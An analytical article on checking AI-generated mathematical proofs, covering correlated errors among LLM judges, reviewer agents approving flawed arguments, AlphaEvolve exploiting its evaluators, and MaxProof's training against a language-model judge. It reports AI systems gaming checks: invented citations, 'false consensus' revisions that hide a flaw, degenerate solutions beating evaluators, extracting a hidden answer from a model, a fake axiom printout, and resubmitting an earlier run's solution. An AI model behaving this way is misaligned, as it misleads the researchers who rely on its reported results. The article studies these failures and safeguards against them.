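The failures are more informative about grading. Referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest ones. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper doesn't contain it. All three referees noticed. On Problem 5, the same model cited a real result but stated that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere",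 a technical phrase that allows exceptions. The organisers wrote in their summary that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error.

Answers from other systems were clearer about what they hadn't proved. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4, for example, made clear that it didn't prove the main result, and the referees found some real progress in it. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. One run isn't enough to tell whether that wording led to the invented theorem, but it is an odd instruction to give a system whose answers someone has to check, because a referee spends much less time on an admitted gap than on a hidden one.

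The organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026.

### Agreement among a few readers

Aletheia's answer to Problem 8 shows that whether specialists accept a proof can depend heavily on which ones are asked. Their agreement may therefore not establish that a proof is correct, even when only a handful of people can read it.

The problem is whether a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, with exactly four meeting at each corner, can always be smoothed in a particular way. Three outside specialists read version B's proof before the deadline and accepted it. Then a mathematician at Google expressed reservations, so the team asked more people. In the end, five of seven judged the proof correct and two judged it incomplete.

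If the team had stopped at three, it would have reported a unanimous verdict. Suppose you picked two of those seven readers at random. The chance that both would accept the proof is

5/7 × 4/6 ≈ 48%.

With three readers it is still 29%. Only two experts assessed Aletheia's answers to Problem 10, and both called them correct. There is no particular reason to doubt their judgment, but a proof as contested as this one could easily get two votes out of two.

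Feng and colleagues say that the seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over how much detail a publishable proof needs. Reassuringly, none of them claimed to have found an error. The proof smooths the surface near each corner and then has to extend the smoothing along the edges, and the doubters wanted more explanation of the extension. Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the problem, read two attempts by public models and found errors at the stage where the work at the corners has to fit with the edges. He thought they could be repaired with a lot of calculation. So I would treat the two dissenting votes as more than a complaint about style.

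The second-round referees had a similar argument over ProofCouncil's answer to that round's Problem 8. The proof relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but they disagreed about whether the answer needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The editors rejected it. Everyone agreed that the proof had a gap, so the final rating depended on how hard each referee thought the gap would be to fill.

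Experts can also recognise a good argument that they weren't expecting. ProofCouncil solved the second round's Problem 5 by a different route from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the answer essentially flawless. They were specialists who read the proof closely without knowing which system wrote it, so their agreement is good evidence that the proof is correct.

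But First Proof's graders had help that graders of an open problem don't have. Each question came with a human solution and someone who knew where the difficulty lay. The organisers' commentary helped persuade OpenAI that its answer to Problem 2 was wrong. Weinberger and two colleagues had already solved Problem 7, and he could show with an example why the shortcut in proof 7A fails. Nobody has published a solution to the Yang–Mills problem, so the five readers will have to find any faulty shortcut for themselves.

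## When several AI agents approve the same proof

Because expert readers are scarce, many research systems have AI agents review each proof and accept it only if all of them approve. This method relies on cross-agent agreement, meaning that several AI agents, or several runs of one model, give the same verdict. Agents can agree on a wrong verdict, as when two Gemini-based checks passed the flawed proof 7A in First Proof. How reliable their agreement is depends mostly on whether they make the same mistakes.

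### What three approvals are worth

Suppose 20% of the proofs an AI system writes are correct, and a language-model judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the judge accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 160 of the 800 wrong ones. An accepted proof therefore has a 53% chance (180/340) of being correct.

Suppose that three such judges read every proof and make their mistakes independently. All three accept about 146 of the correct proofs (0.9³, or 73%) and about 6 of the wrong ones (0.2³, or 0.8%). A proof with three approvals therefore has a 96% chance of being correct.

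Suppose instead that 10% of the wrong proofs fool every judge, perhaps because the error involves a topic that all the models learned badly. Each of the other wrong proofs fools each judge one time in nine. A single judge still accepts 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of the wrong proofs, so testing judges one at a time would not reveal the difference. But the 80 proofs that fool every judge all get three approvals, as does about one other wrong proof. The chance that a proof with three approvals is correct is only 146/227, or 64%.

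In general, let π be the share of proofs that are correct, a the chance that a judge accepts a correct proof, s the share of wrong proofs that fool every judge, and c the chance that a judge accepts one of the other wrong proofs. If n judges read a proof and all approve it, then

P(correct) = πaⁿ / (πaⁿ + (1 − π)[s + (1 − s)cⁿ]).

Setting s to zero gives the independent case.

| Judges, all approving | Independent mistakes | 10% of wrong proofs fool everyone |
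|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 84% | 65% |
| 3 | 96% | 64% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 47% |

The chance of correctness, shown in the last column, falls after the second judge because each extra judge wrongly rejects some correct proofs, while the 80 wrong proofs that fool everyone always pass. A proof approved by ten judges is less likely to be correct than a proof approved by one. This decline depends on the judges rejecting different correct proofs. If they all rejected the same ones, extra judges wouldn't lower the chance of correctness, but it could never rise above 180/260, or 69%.

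### How often language models make the same mistakes

A shared error is a mistake that several verifiers make on the same input for a common reason. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such errors in the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

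Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If that also holds for proofs, a panel of the best available models is more likely to make the same mistakes than its mix of companies and architectures suggests.

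Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges directly. Each judge had to say which of two responses was better, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. They first tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was about 0.21. They then calculated the "effective" number of judges,

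n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5. This means that the average verdict of the ten judges is about as noisy as the average of 3.5 independent ones. It doesn't mean that three or four of the ten would do just as well.

As the number of judges n grows, n_eff approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which caps what extra judges can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts this limit at about 2.6 for a panel that judged how pairs of sentences relate. On two of the three datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. On the third, the panel beat the best judge by 0.2 points.

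Stronger judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Three approvals from them gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. The invented example above has a correlation of 0.44 between two judges' errors on wrong proofs, so if anything it understates how strongly judges' errors are correlated.

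The 0.56 may be a little too high because some of the trusted labels may be wrong. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is counted as mistaken, so the judges appear to share an error. Very accurate judges make few real errors, so bad labels would account for a larger share of their apparent ones. The same problem could affect the finding about accurate models in Kim and colleagues' study. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten weaker judges, but the same test on the stronger judges would be more demanding.

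None of these studies used mathematical proofs, and agreement sometimes works well. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and agreement across different models decided which to pick. This beat the other practical methods, including a single model acting as verifier, on every benchmark that wasn't too easy. On a 2024 maths competition, it did as well as a selector that knew the right answers. The gain came from the models making different mistakes, and the formula that predicted the gain includes a floor for the mistakes they share.

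Agreement on a numerical answer is stronger evidence than agreement on whether a proof is correct. Two models that make independent errors will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. Two judges of a proof can only say yes or no, so they can easily agree by accident.

### Unanimous approval, debate and step-by-step checking

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested unanimous approval on proofs from undergraduate courses and doctoral exams. They trained a judge on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs, plus some repaired ones. The judge reads each new proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if the judge approves it every time. On 94 proofs that the judge hadn't seen in training, requiring all eight approvals raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

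Requiring all eight readings to approve a proof, instead of just one, rejected only two more correct proofs in every hundred, although the system still rejected about one correct proof in five overall. Such a small loss is a sign that the readings were not independent. Eight independent readings would all have accepted only 0.814⁸, or 19%, of the correct proofs and fewer than one in 100,000 of the wrong ones. In practice, all eight accepted 79% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of the wrong proofs that passed one reading passed all eight. If 20% of proofs are correct to begin with, one approval from this judge raises the chance that a proof is correct to 47%, and eight approvals raise it to 57%.

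The judge in the opening example accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, which is also better than any of the eleven off-the-shelf models that Kong and colleagues tested on a larger set of 888 proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, accepted 79% of the correct proofs and 27% of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% and 62%, so its approval would raise the chance that a proof is correct from 20% to only 28%. The researchers had picked proofs that were hard to judge, so these models would probably do better on a more ordinary selection.

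Several agents can also debate a solution before approving it. In the system presented in *When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2026), five agents with different roles examine a solution separately, then exchange arguments for up to five rounds. They can't approve a solution just because nobody has found an error; they need positive evidence that it is right. The test set had 195 hard-to-check variants of 58 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar competitions. Of the solutions the debate system approved, 92.5% were correct, compared with 55.1% for a single judge, and it made 8.3 times fewer false acceptances.

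Sun and colleagues' abstract doesn't report how often correct solutions were rejected, but its other figures give some indication. The single judge accepted about 0.81 wrong solutions for every correct one, and the debate system accepted about 0.08, a tenfold drop. If both judged the same solutions, the number of wrong solutions accepted fell only 8.3-fold, so the debate system must have accepted about 20% more correct solutions than the single judge. That would mean it was better at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. However, its accuracy measured by problem was only 59.8%, so it may still have rejected many correct solutions.

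Both of these methods have agents judge a whole proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* attributes some failures to "context poisoning", in which plausible surrounding text hides a faulty step. Its method therefore has an agent expand each step into a longer argument and list everything the step relies on. Any outside theorem needs either a proof or a precise citation. The agent can call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error, which it must then recheck. The agent accepts the proof once it has verified every step, and rejects the proof if it confirms an error or stops making progress.

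The test used 21 proofs from First Proof that experts had already judged. A model asked to assess each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten wrong ones. The step-by-step agent rejected all ten, but it also failed to verify three of the eleven correct ones because it got stuck on assumptions that specialists leave unstated. Ten wrong proofs are too few to show that the method is sound. A checker that accepted a quarter of all wrong proofs would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting all ten.

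### How reviewers come to approve a flawed argument

In all of these tests, the proof stays the same while the agents judge it, whereas in a research system the agent that wrote the proof can usually see the objections and try again.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system of the same name, in which a mathematician directs a team of agents based on Gemini models. A coordinating agent writes up each line of work as a report, and several reviewer agents check the report's logic, references and code. The coordinating agent revises the report until every reviewer approves, with the same reviewers reading each new version. If it can't get their approval, it can stop revising, and the user sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved problems.

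The reviewers often help. On one combinatorics problem, they pointed out several logical errors, which the agents corrected before reaching the right answer. The system solved 48% of problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 19% for the underlying Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Review was only one of several differences between the two, and the system used much more computation.

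AI reviewers sometimes approve an argument that is still wrong, which Zheng and colleagues call "reviewer-pleasing bias" or "false consensus". An agent that can't fix a flaw in its argument still has to satisfy the reviewers, so it keeps revising, and it can end up with a version in which they no longer detect the flaw. For example, suppose a proof needs a bound that the agent can't establish, and a reviewer objects to the line that asserts it. The agent rewrites the proof so that the bound follows from two technical lemmas, one of which implicitly assumes the bound. The line now appears justified, and the reviewer approves. Zheng and colleagues say that false consensus is relatively rare, but they don't say how often it happens or identify a particular proof. They add that people can also find such arguments hard to untangle.

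Revision weakens even independent judges. Return to the three judges whose agreement was worth 96%, and give every rejected proof up to 20 attempts, with fresh verdicts each time. Nearly all the correct proofs eventually get three approvals. A wrong proof has a 0.8% chance on each attempt, which adds up to

1 − 0.992²⁰ ≈ 15%.

The chance that an approved proof is correct falls from 96% to 63%, about the same as when 10% of the wrong proofs fooled every judge. This calculation assumes that revisions neither repair the wrong proofs nor make their errors harder to see, but an agent that learns from objections may do either. Keeping the same reviewers, as the AI co-mathematician does, lets them check whether the agent has dealt with an earlier objection, but they will also have read the agent's attempts to persuade them.

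Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers and their own writing, and an author agent could exploit both tendencies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore requires a known limit on the chance that a judge accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the author agent uses. Nobody has established such a limit for the reviewers described here.

Agents can also make the same mistake because they have seen the same material. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *QED* that when one session of a model both writes and checks a proof, its earlier reasoning is still in its context and predisposes it to accept the argument. Their earliest attempts used separate calls to the same model, so the checker couldn't see the reasoning behind the proof. The checker still often missed subtle flaws, which the researchers attribute to the two calls having the same reasoning tendencies.

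The finished system, QED, shows the checkers only the problem and the written proof. One checker compares the theorem word by word with the original problem, looks up every citation, and checks that the proof's parts fit together. If the proof passes, another checker goes through it line by line. In runs where GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidates, and experts confirmed all 17.

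This is the best evidence here that AI reviewers can be reliable on open problems, even though the system's author and checkers shared all their training. Narrower tasks and separate contexts seem to have helped a lot. But if 16% of the proofs QED accepts were wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 correct ones in a row. That calculation assumes the 17 proofs are independent, but many probably came from the same few projects, since QED solved only five of its 18 research projects. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

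When AI agents share training and source material, their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, even when none of them is reviewing anything. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes an economist's attempt to use AI agents in three ways on a problem about grade inflation. Two runs that never saw each other's output arrived at the same unusual formula, which measures how well connected students and courses are. Koren takes this as a reason for more confidence, but both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and started from a published model that already treated students and courses as a network. The formula may well be right, but using the same AI and the same starting point could also have led both runs to the same wrong formula.

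### When disagreement is informative

In *Viva La Vida* (2026), the Berkeley researchers Xu, Zheng and Han recorded every model call that a system of this kind made while it worked on an open problem. The problem was to find the best way to send a message while an adversary erases part of the conversation. Some codes are known to survive the erasure of 3/5 of all the bits exchanged, and none can survive 2/3, but the exact threshold is unknown. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed each claimed solution, and all three had to approve it.

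Twelve attempts reached the reviewers. Gemini approved three of them, so a system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have reported a solution three times. All three claimed that the threshold is exactly 2/3, and Gemini described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". GPT rejected all three, and Claude approved none of the attempts it reviewed. At least one of the three must have been Gemini's own work, because only two of the twelve attempts came from another model. No expert has judged the attempts, but Xu and colleagues say they have seen no progress on the problem.

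The system's rejections were less informative than they looked. In ten of the twelve reviews, Claude returned an error or an answer the software couldn't read, and the software recorded this as a rejection. Since approval had to be unanimous, the system could not have accepted even a perfect proof in those ten cases. One attempt was recorded as having three rejections, but only GPT and Gemini had assessed it. Refusing to approve a proof after a technical failure is sensible, but the software should have recorded the failure as a missing vote.

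The system also stored useful lemmas from both proofs and reviews in a library that all its runs shared. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One of them corrected the arithmetic in a failed argument, but the library presented it as a result in its own right. About 12% of the answers that agents later got from the library cited at least one lemma of this kind. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to errors, but a remark by one reviewer can become a premise for many later proofs in this way.

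When judges are similar, a split vote can be better evidence that a proof is correct than unanimous approval. In the example where 10% of wrong proofs fool everyone, a proof that two judges accept and the third rejects has a 67% chance of being correct, slightly higher than the 64% after three approvals. The rejection shows that the proof isn't one of those that fool everyone, which make up nearly all of the wrong proofs that get unanimous approval. With fully independent judges, the same split would give only 39%. Still, no sensible system would prefer proofs with a vote against them.

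A split vote is an easy way to choose which proofs people should read. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports 17 cases in which an automated verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed about a proof. The researchers read all 17 and found that the verifier was wrong in 13, including ten in which it had accepted a faulty solution. This method can't find errors that both models miss, so it would make sense to read some of the unanimously approved proofs as well.

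The reason a reviewer gives matters more than the vote. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 of the correct proofs in Kong and colleagues' larger test, and in 94 cases it was being too strict, for example about conventional omissions. When it rejected wrong proofs, its explanation failed to match the experts' analysis about a quarter of the time. A specific objection is easier to check. In Koren's experiment, an OpenAI model told to attack Claude's work exposed three false claims, including one that a proposed payment scheme would balance its budget. (The rest of the mathematics is still unverified, as Koren stresses.)

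Disagreement between agents stops being useful when it goes on too long. The AI co-mathematician's agents sometimes get stuck in a cycle of revisions and rejections, and their reasoning gets steadily worse. Early users learned to recognise these cycles and to trust the resulting reports less.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used an AI reviewer's objection to help solve an open problem on finite groups. A finite group can be described by a list of generators and the relations between them, and the problem asks whether every finite group has such a description in which removing any relation would make the group infinite. Lackenby asked the AI co-mathematician, which returned a proof that one of its own reviewers had marked as flawed. He thought the strategy was clever, read the reviewer's criticism and realised he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof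 that the answer is yes.

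## AlphaEvolve and numerical evaluators that accept invalid solutions

The answers to some mathematical questions are objects that a program can measure, so nobody has to judge an argument. One example is how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions the answer is unknown, but anyone who claims an arrangement of 593 spheres can list their positions, and a program can check whether any two overlap. Clever writing can't change the program's result, but the program checks only the conditions in its code.

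### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for objects of this kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 67 problems.

The user usually writes the evaluator, a program that scores each candidate object. A language model then edits programs that produce these objects. AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs, scores what they produce, and gives some of the high-scoring programs back to the model to edit again. In the sphere problem, each sphere had a radius of 1, so two spheres overlapped if the distance d between their centres was less than 2. The evaluator added a penalty of 2 − d for each overlapping pair. A total penalty of zero would mean a valid arrangement. AlphaEvolve raised the record in eleven dimensions from 592 spheres to 593.

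In the mode the team used most, each program is a search method that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. A single edit by the language model can therefore lead the computer to try millions of objects, and a few thousand edits can lead it to try billions. The evaluator gives the same object the same score every time, so any gap in its checks stays until somebody fixes it.

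### Solutions that exploited the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's reward hacking a "cheating phenomenon". Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that the system was "extremely good" at finding exploits, such as using degenerate solutions or taking advantage of lenient scoring of approximate ones.

One case involved networks of points joined by links. A network with many links must contain some triangles (three points all joined to each other), and the problem was to find the fewest it can contain at each density of links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, so this tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a graph of triangle density against link density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points on the graph with straight lines and measured the area underneath,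 and a smaller area was better.

The straight lines created the loophole. A very large network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two-thirds of them must have at least about 22.2% of all possible triangles. Midway between these densities, a straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. The real curve bulges above the line, so the line passes through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, which gave it a better score than the true optimum.

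The team replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network. Removing links can't create triangles, and adding a share δ of the possible links raises the minimum triangle density by at most 3δ. The new evaluator therefore used a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right. These lines are never below the true curve. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer.

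The researchers could spot this exploit because they knew the best possible score. That score is unknown for an open problem, although a proven limit can help. The first problem they tried asks for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its size. Mathematicians had found a function that scores about 0.37 and proved that none can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. A false score of 0.40 would have been much harder to dismiss because it is below the proven limit.

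The researchers say that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A computer can calculate the overlap of a step function from a finite sum, so there is no estimate to exploit. They don't report a second attempt, but this approach improved the known bounds on several similar problems.

AlphaEvolve also exploited a language model. In a guessing game, its programs earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden function and could spend 10 to question a cheap model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. The programs found phrasings that sometimes got the model to reveal it anyway. In one reply, for example, the model said it was straightforward to decide whether "the function 1/(x+6)" was periodic. The team then restricted the model to answering yes or no, and counted any other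 reply as yes. That worked better, but the model still often gave wrong answers.

### A function that passes at every test point

Many conditions have to hold everywhere, but an evaluator can test them at only a finite number of points. Suppose the task is to find a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the smallest possible area under its graph. The best score is zero, from f(x) = 0. Suppose also that the evaluator looks for negative values only at the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Now consider

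f(x) = −sin²(πNx).

At x = k/N this equals −sin²(πk), which is zero because the sine of any whole multiple of π is zero, so the function passes every test. Between the test points it is negative, and it reaches −1 halfway between each adjacent pair. Its area is −1/2, which beats the best valid score. Multiplying the function by a million gives another function that passes, with an area of −500,000.

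On a real computer, rounding would make some of the tested values slightly negative, so a strict test might reject the function by luck. But rounding does the same to valid functions, and programmers usually allow a small tolerance for it.

Doubling the number of test points catches this function but not −sin²(2πNx). Random test points would catch both almost immediately, but they can miss a narrow dip. If a function is negative on only one ten-thousandth of the interval, 1,000 random points will miss it about 90% of the time.

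Exact arithmetic, which uses fractions instead of rounded decimals, doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the function really is zero at every test point. It works when a finite number of exact checks covers the whole function. For example, a step function with 50,000 steps has at most 50,000 different values, so checking them all can prove that it is never negative. But the search then can't consider other kinds of function, and exact arithmetic is slow. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast "leaky" evaluator that used rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions.

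Interval bounds deal with the spaces between the test points. Suppose the slope of f is never steeper than L. Every x is within 1/(2N) of a test point, so

f(x) ≥ (smallest tested value) − L/(2N).

For −sin²(πNx), the steepest slope is πN, so the formula gives a lower bound of only −π/2. An evaluator that requires a lower bound of at least zero would reject the function.

This method needs more test points when a valid function comes close to zero. If the slope is at most 10 and the smallest tested value is 0.1, then N = 50 is enough. If the smallest value is 0.001, N has to be 5,000, and a similar problem in two dimensions would need tens of millions of points. Somebody also has to prove the limit on the slope, because an estimate from sampled points could miss a steeper slope between them.

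A valid function that touches zero fails this test, however many points the test uses. For example, x² − x + 1/4 fails because it is zero at x = 1/2. A separate proof takes only one line, since the function equals (x − 1/2)² and a square is never negative. Finding such a proof for every candidate would take far too long, but it can be worth doing for the best candidate.

Georgiev and colleagues used a rigorous bound in a three-dimensional version of the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest object that can get through a corridor with two turns. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best object at 1.84. When they counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move, they got a lower bound of 1.81, which still exceeds the 1.77 they estimated for the best earlier candidate.

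### Constructions and universal claims

A search for a single object can use a fast evaluator and leave the strict check until the end. For 593 spheres, the strict check covers 175,528 pairs. Rounding often keeps the total penalty from reaching exactly zero, but Georgiev and colleagues found that a penalty below about 10⁻²⁰ was enough to prove that a valid arrangement existed nearby.

They didn't do this for every result. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere chosen so that, for any polynomial up to a certain degree, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. The team accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸, and some of these sets improved on the published records. They left the proof that an exact design exists near each set to future work, so for now the sets are only strong candidates.

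An arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one of the same size, without overlapping, proves that the maximum in eleven dimensions is at least 593. Mathematicians have proved that it is at most 868. To lower that limit, someone would have to rule out every arrangement of 868 spheres. There are infinitely many, so no finite number of failed searches is enough. Similarly, AlphaEvolve found seven equal cylinders that all touch each other, with an error of about 10⁻²³, but with eight cylinders it never got the error below 0.003. This suggests that eight is impossible but doesn't prove it.

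A finite test also can't show that a method works for every whole number n. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. The team asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked for all n, but scored programs only on values of n that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tilings for those values, but one program that did so gave inconsistent results for other values of n.

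Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that AI-based mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result. The researchers used both for their work on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They studied these sets in spaces where the coordinates are remainders after division by a prime number. AlphaEvolve found constructions in three dimensions that worked for many primes, and Deep Think wrote proofs of formulas for their sizes. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also had AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, translate the proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof and gave no exact formula to compare, so the researchers checked it by hand.

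Numerical results can still reveal mathematicians' mistakes. In a problem about polynomials, the team thought it knew exactly which versions of an inequality were true, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that some stronger versions were also true. When the researchers examined the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

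### Improvements on 23 of 67 problems

AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems and matched them on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It fell short on the remaining eight. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering an upper bound in a problem posed by Erdős from about 0.380927 to 0.380924. The count doesn't show which improvements have a rigorous proof, which matters for results such as the spherical designs.

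Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team took a day or two for each, often without being experts in the field. The team also set out to report every problem it tried, including those it attempted only briefly. This record is valuable because, as Tao warned, AI's successes in mathematics are scattered among many unreported failures.

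### How later systems guard their evaluators

The simplest approach is to keep repairing the evaluator. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026) used a related kind of search to design solar panels. The first designs scored extremely well because they broke the laws of physics, for example with tiers that floated in the air. A coding agent and a human expert examined the designs, changed the scoring code or the physics simulator to rule out the exploits, and ran the search again, repeating this as needed. The method depends on someone recognising each exploit, and an exploit is harder to recognise in an irregular function than in a solar panel with floating tiers.

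*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the researchers tightened the evaluators from OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, after seeing reward hacking on one problem. They also set the numerical tolerance to zero when verifying some of their results, so that no solution could pass by breaking a rule very slightly. The language model could see the evaluator's code while it edited programs, which showed it exactly what a valid solution requires but would also make any remaining loophole easier to find.

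*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a system that combines several safeguards. The researchers had AI agents attack it in four separate reviews, which found two defects. One was a rounding error that could make a bound one step too low, such as 10,000 where exact arithmetic gives 10,001. The researchers rechecked their published bounds with exact arithmetic, and none changed. They now require this check for every such bound they report.

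The other defect was in how the system checked Lean proofs. It read the list of axioms from Lean's printed output, but a submitted file could print a fake list, and the original check accepted a "proof" of a contradiction this way. A separate program now gets the axioms directly from Lean, and a regular test adds a false axiom to confirm that the system rejects it.

The evaluator also runs as a separate service, so the agent proposing solutions can't change the record of what it submitted or how many attempts it has used. That record matters because the model once found the best solution from an earlier run and submitted it as its own. The solution was valid, so a check of the mathematics alone would have accepted it. The system can detect exact copies, but the researchers note that a model could still use leaked data without copying it verbatim.

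## MaxProof and training against a language-model judge

When AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole, the team could repair the evaluator and run the search again. A loophole does more lasting damage when developers train a model on the verifier's scores, because the model learns to exploit it on new problems. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran into this when it trained a model to write proofs using scores from a language-model judge.

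### Rising marks and worse proofs

The training method was reinforcement learning. A model writes several attempts at a problem, a judge marks each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This produces far too many proofs for people to mark.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how MiniMax trained two generations of its models, M2 and M3. For M2, a single judge marked each proof against a marking scheme. The marks looked good for several hundred training steps, while the average visible proof nearly tripled in length, from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Most proofs began to follow one template, with numbered steps, a "Verification" section and a final answer. At the hardest points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of an argument. It also picked up wording that this judge favoured.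 A MiniMax blog post about the same work, also titled *MaxProof*, adds that the share of proofs opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%.

None of these habits makes a proof wrong, and numbered steps can make one easier to read. But the team had a second judge re-mark 30 proofs from training steps 200 to 250 that had received full marks. It rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. Its average mark was 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.99 from the training judge. The team calls the second judge an "expert judge", but it seems to have been another language model.

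### A full-marks proof about "unlucky" numbers

One of the full-marks proofs answers a question from a 2010 Russian contest for ninth-graders. A positive whole number n is "unlucky" if there are no whole numbers x and y, both greater than 1, such that

n = (x² − 1)/(y² − 1).

For example, 8 is not unlucky, because (5² − 1)/(2² − 1) = 24/3 = 8. Chen and colleagues summarise the task as finding all the unlucky numbers.

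The model began by rewriting the equation as x² − ny² = 1 − n. This always has the solution x = y = 1, which the problem doesn't allow. The model wrote that if n is not a square, a standard technique turns that solution into larger ones, so n is not unlucky. It didn't carry out the technique, but this part is right. For any such n, there are positive whole numbers u and v with u² − nv² = 1, and then x = u + nv and y = u + v solve the problem.

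That leaves the squares, n = m². The model correctly said that 4 is unlucky and that larger even squares are not. It then claimed that every odd square from 9 upwards is unlucky. For squares, the equation becomes

(my − x)(my + x) = m² − 1,

so the question is whether any way of splitting m² − 1 into two factors gives a permitted x and y. The model wrote that "further analysis through factorization and substitution" ruled out every pair of factors, but it didn't give the analysis.

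Take m = 15. Then m² − 1 = 224 = 4 × 56. Setting 15y − x = 4 and 15y + x = 56 gives y = 2 and x = 26, and indeed

(26² − 1)/(2² − 1) = 675/3 = 225 = 15².

So 225 is an odd square that is not unlucky, and the claim is false.

The paper gives a different refutation, which is wrong. The second judge was right to reject the proof, but its reason was the false claim that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), which Chen and colleagues repeat in their discussion. The right-hand side is 8, as shown above, and 9 is unlucky. With m = 3, the two factors must multiply to 8. The pair 1 × 8 gives no whole number y, and 2 × 4 gives y = 1, which the problem excludes. The model's boxed final answer, "infinitely many", is correct, because the square of every odd prime is unlucky.

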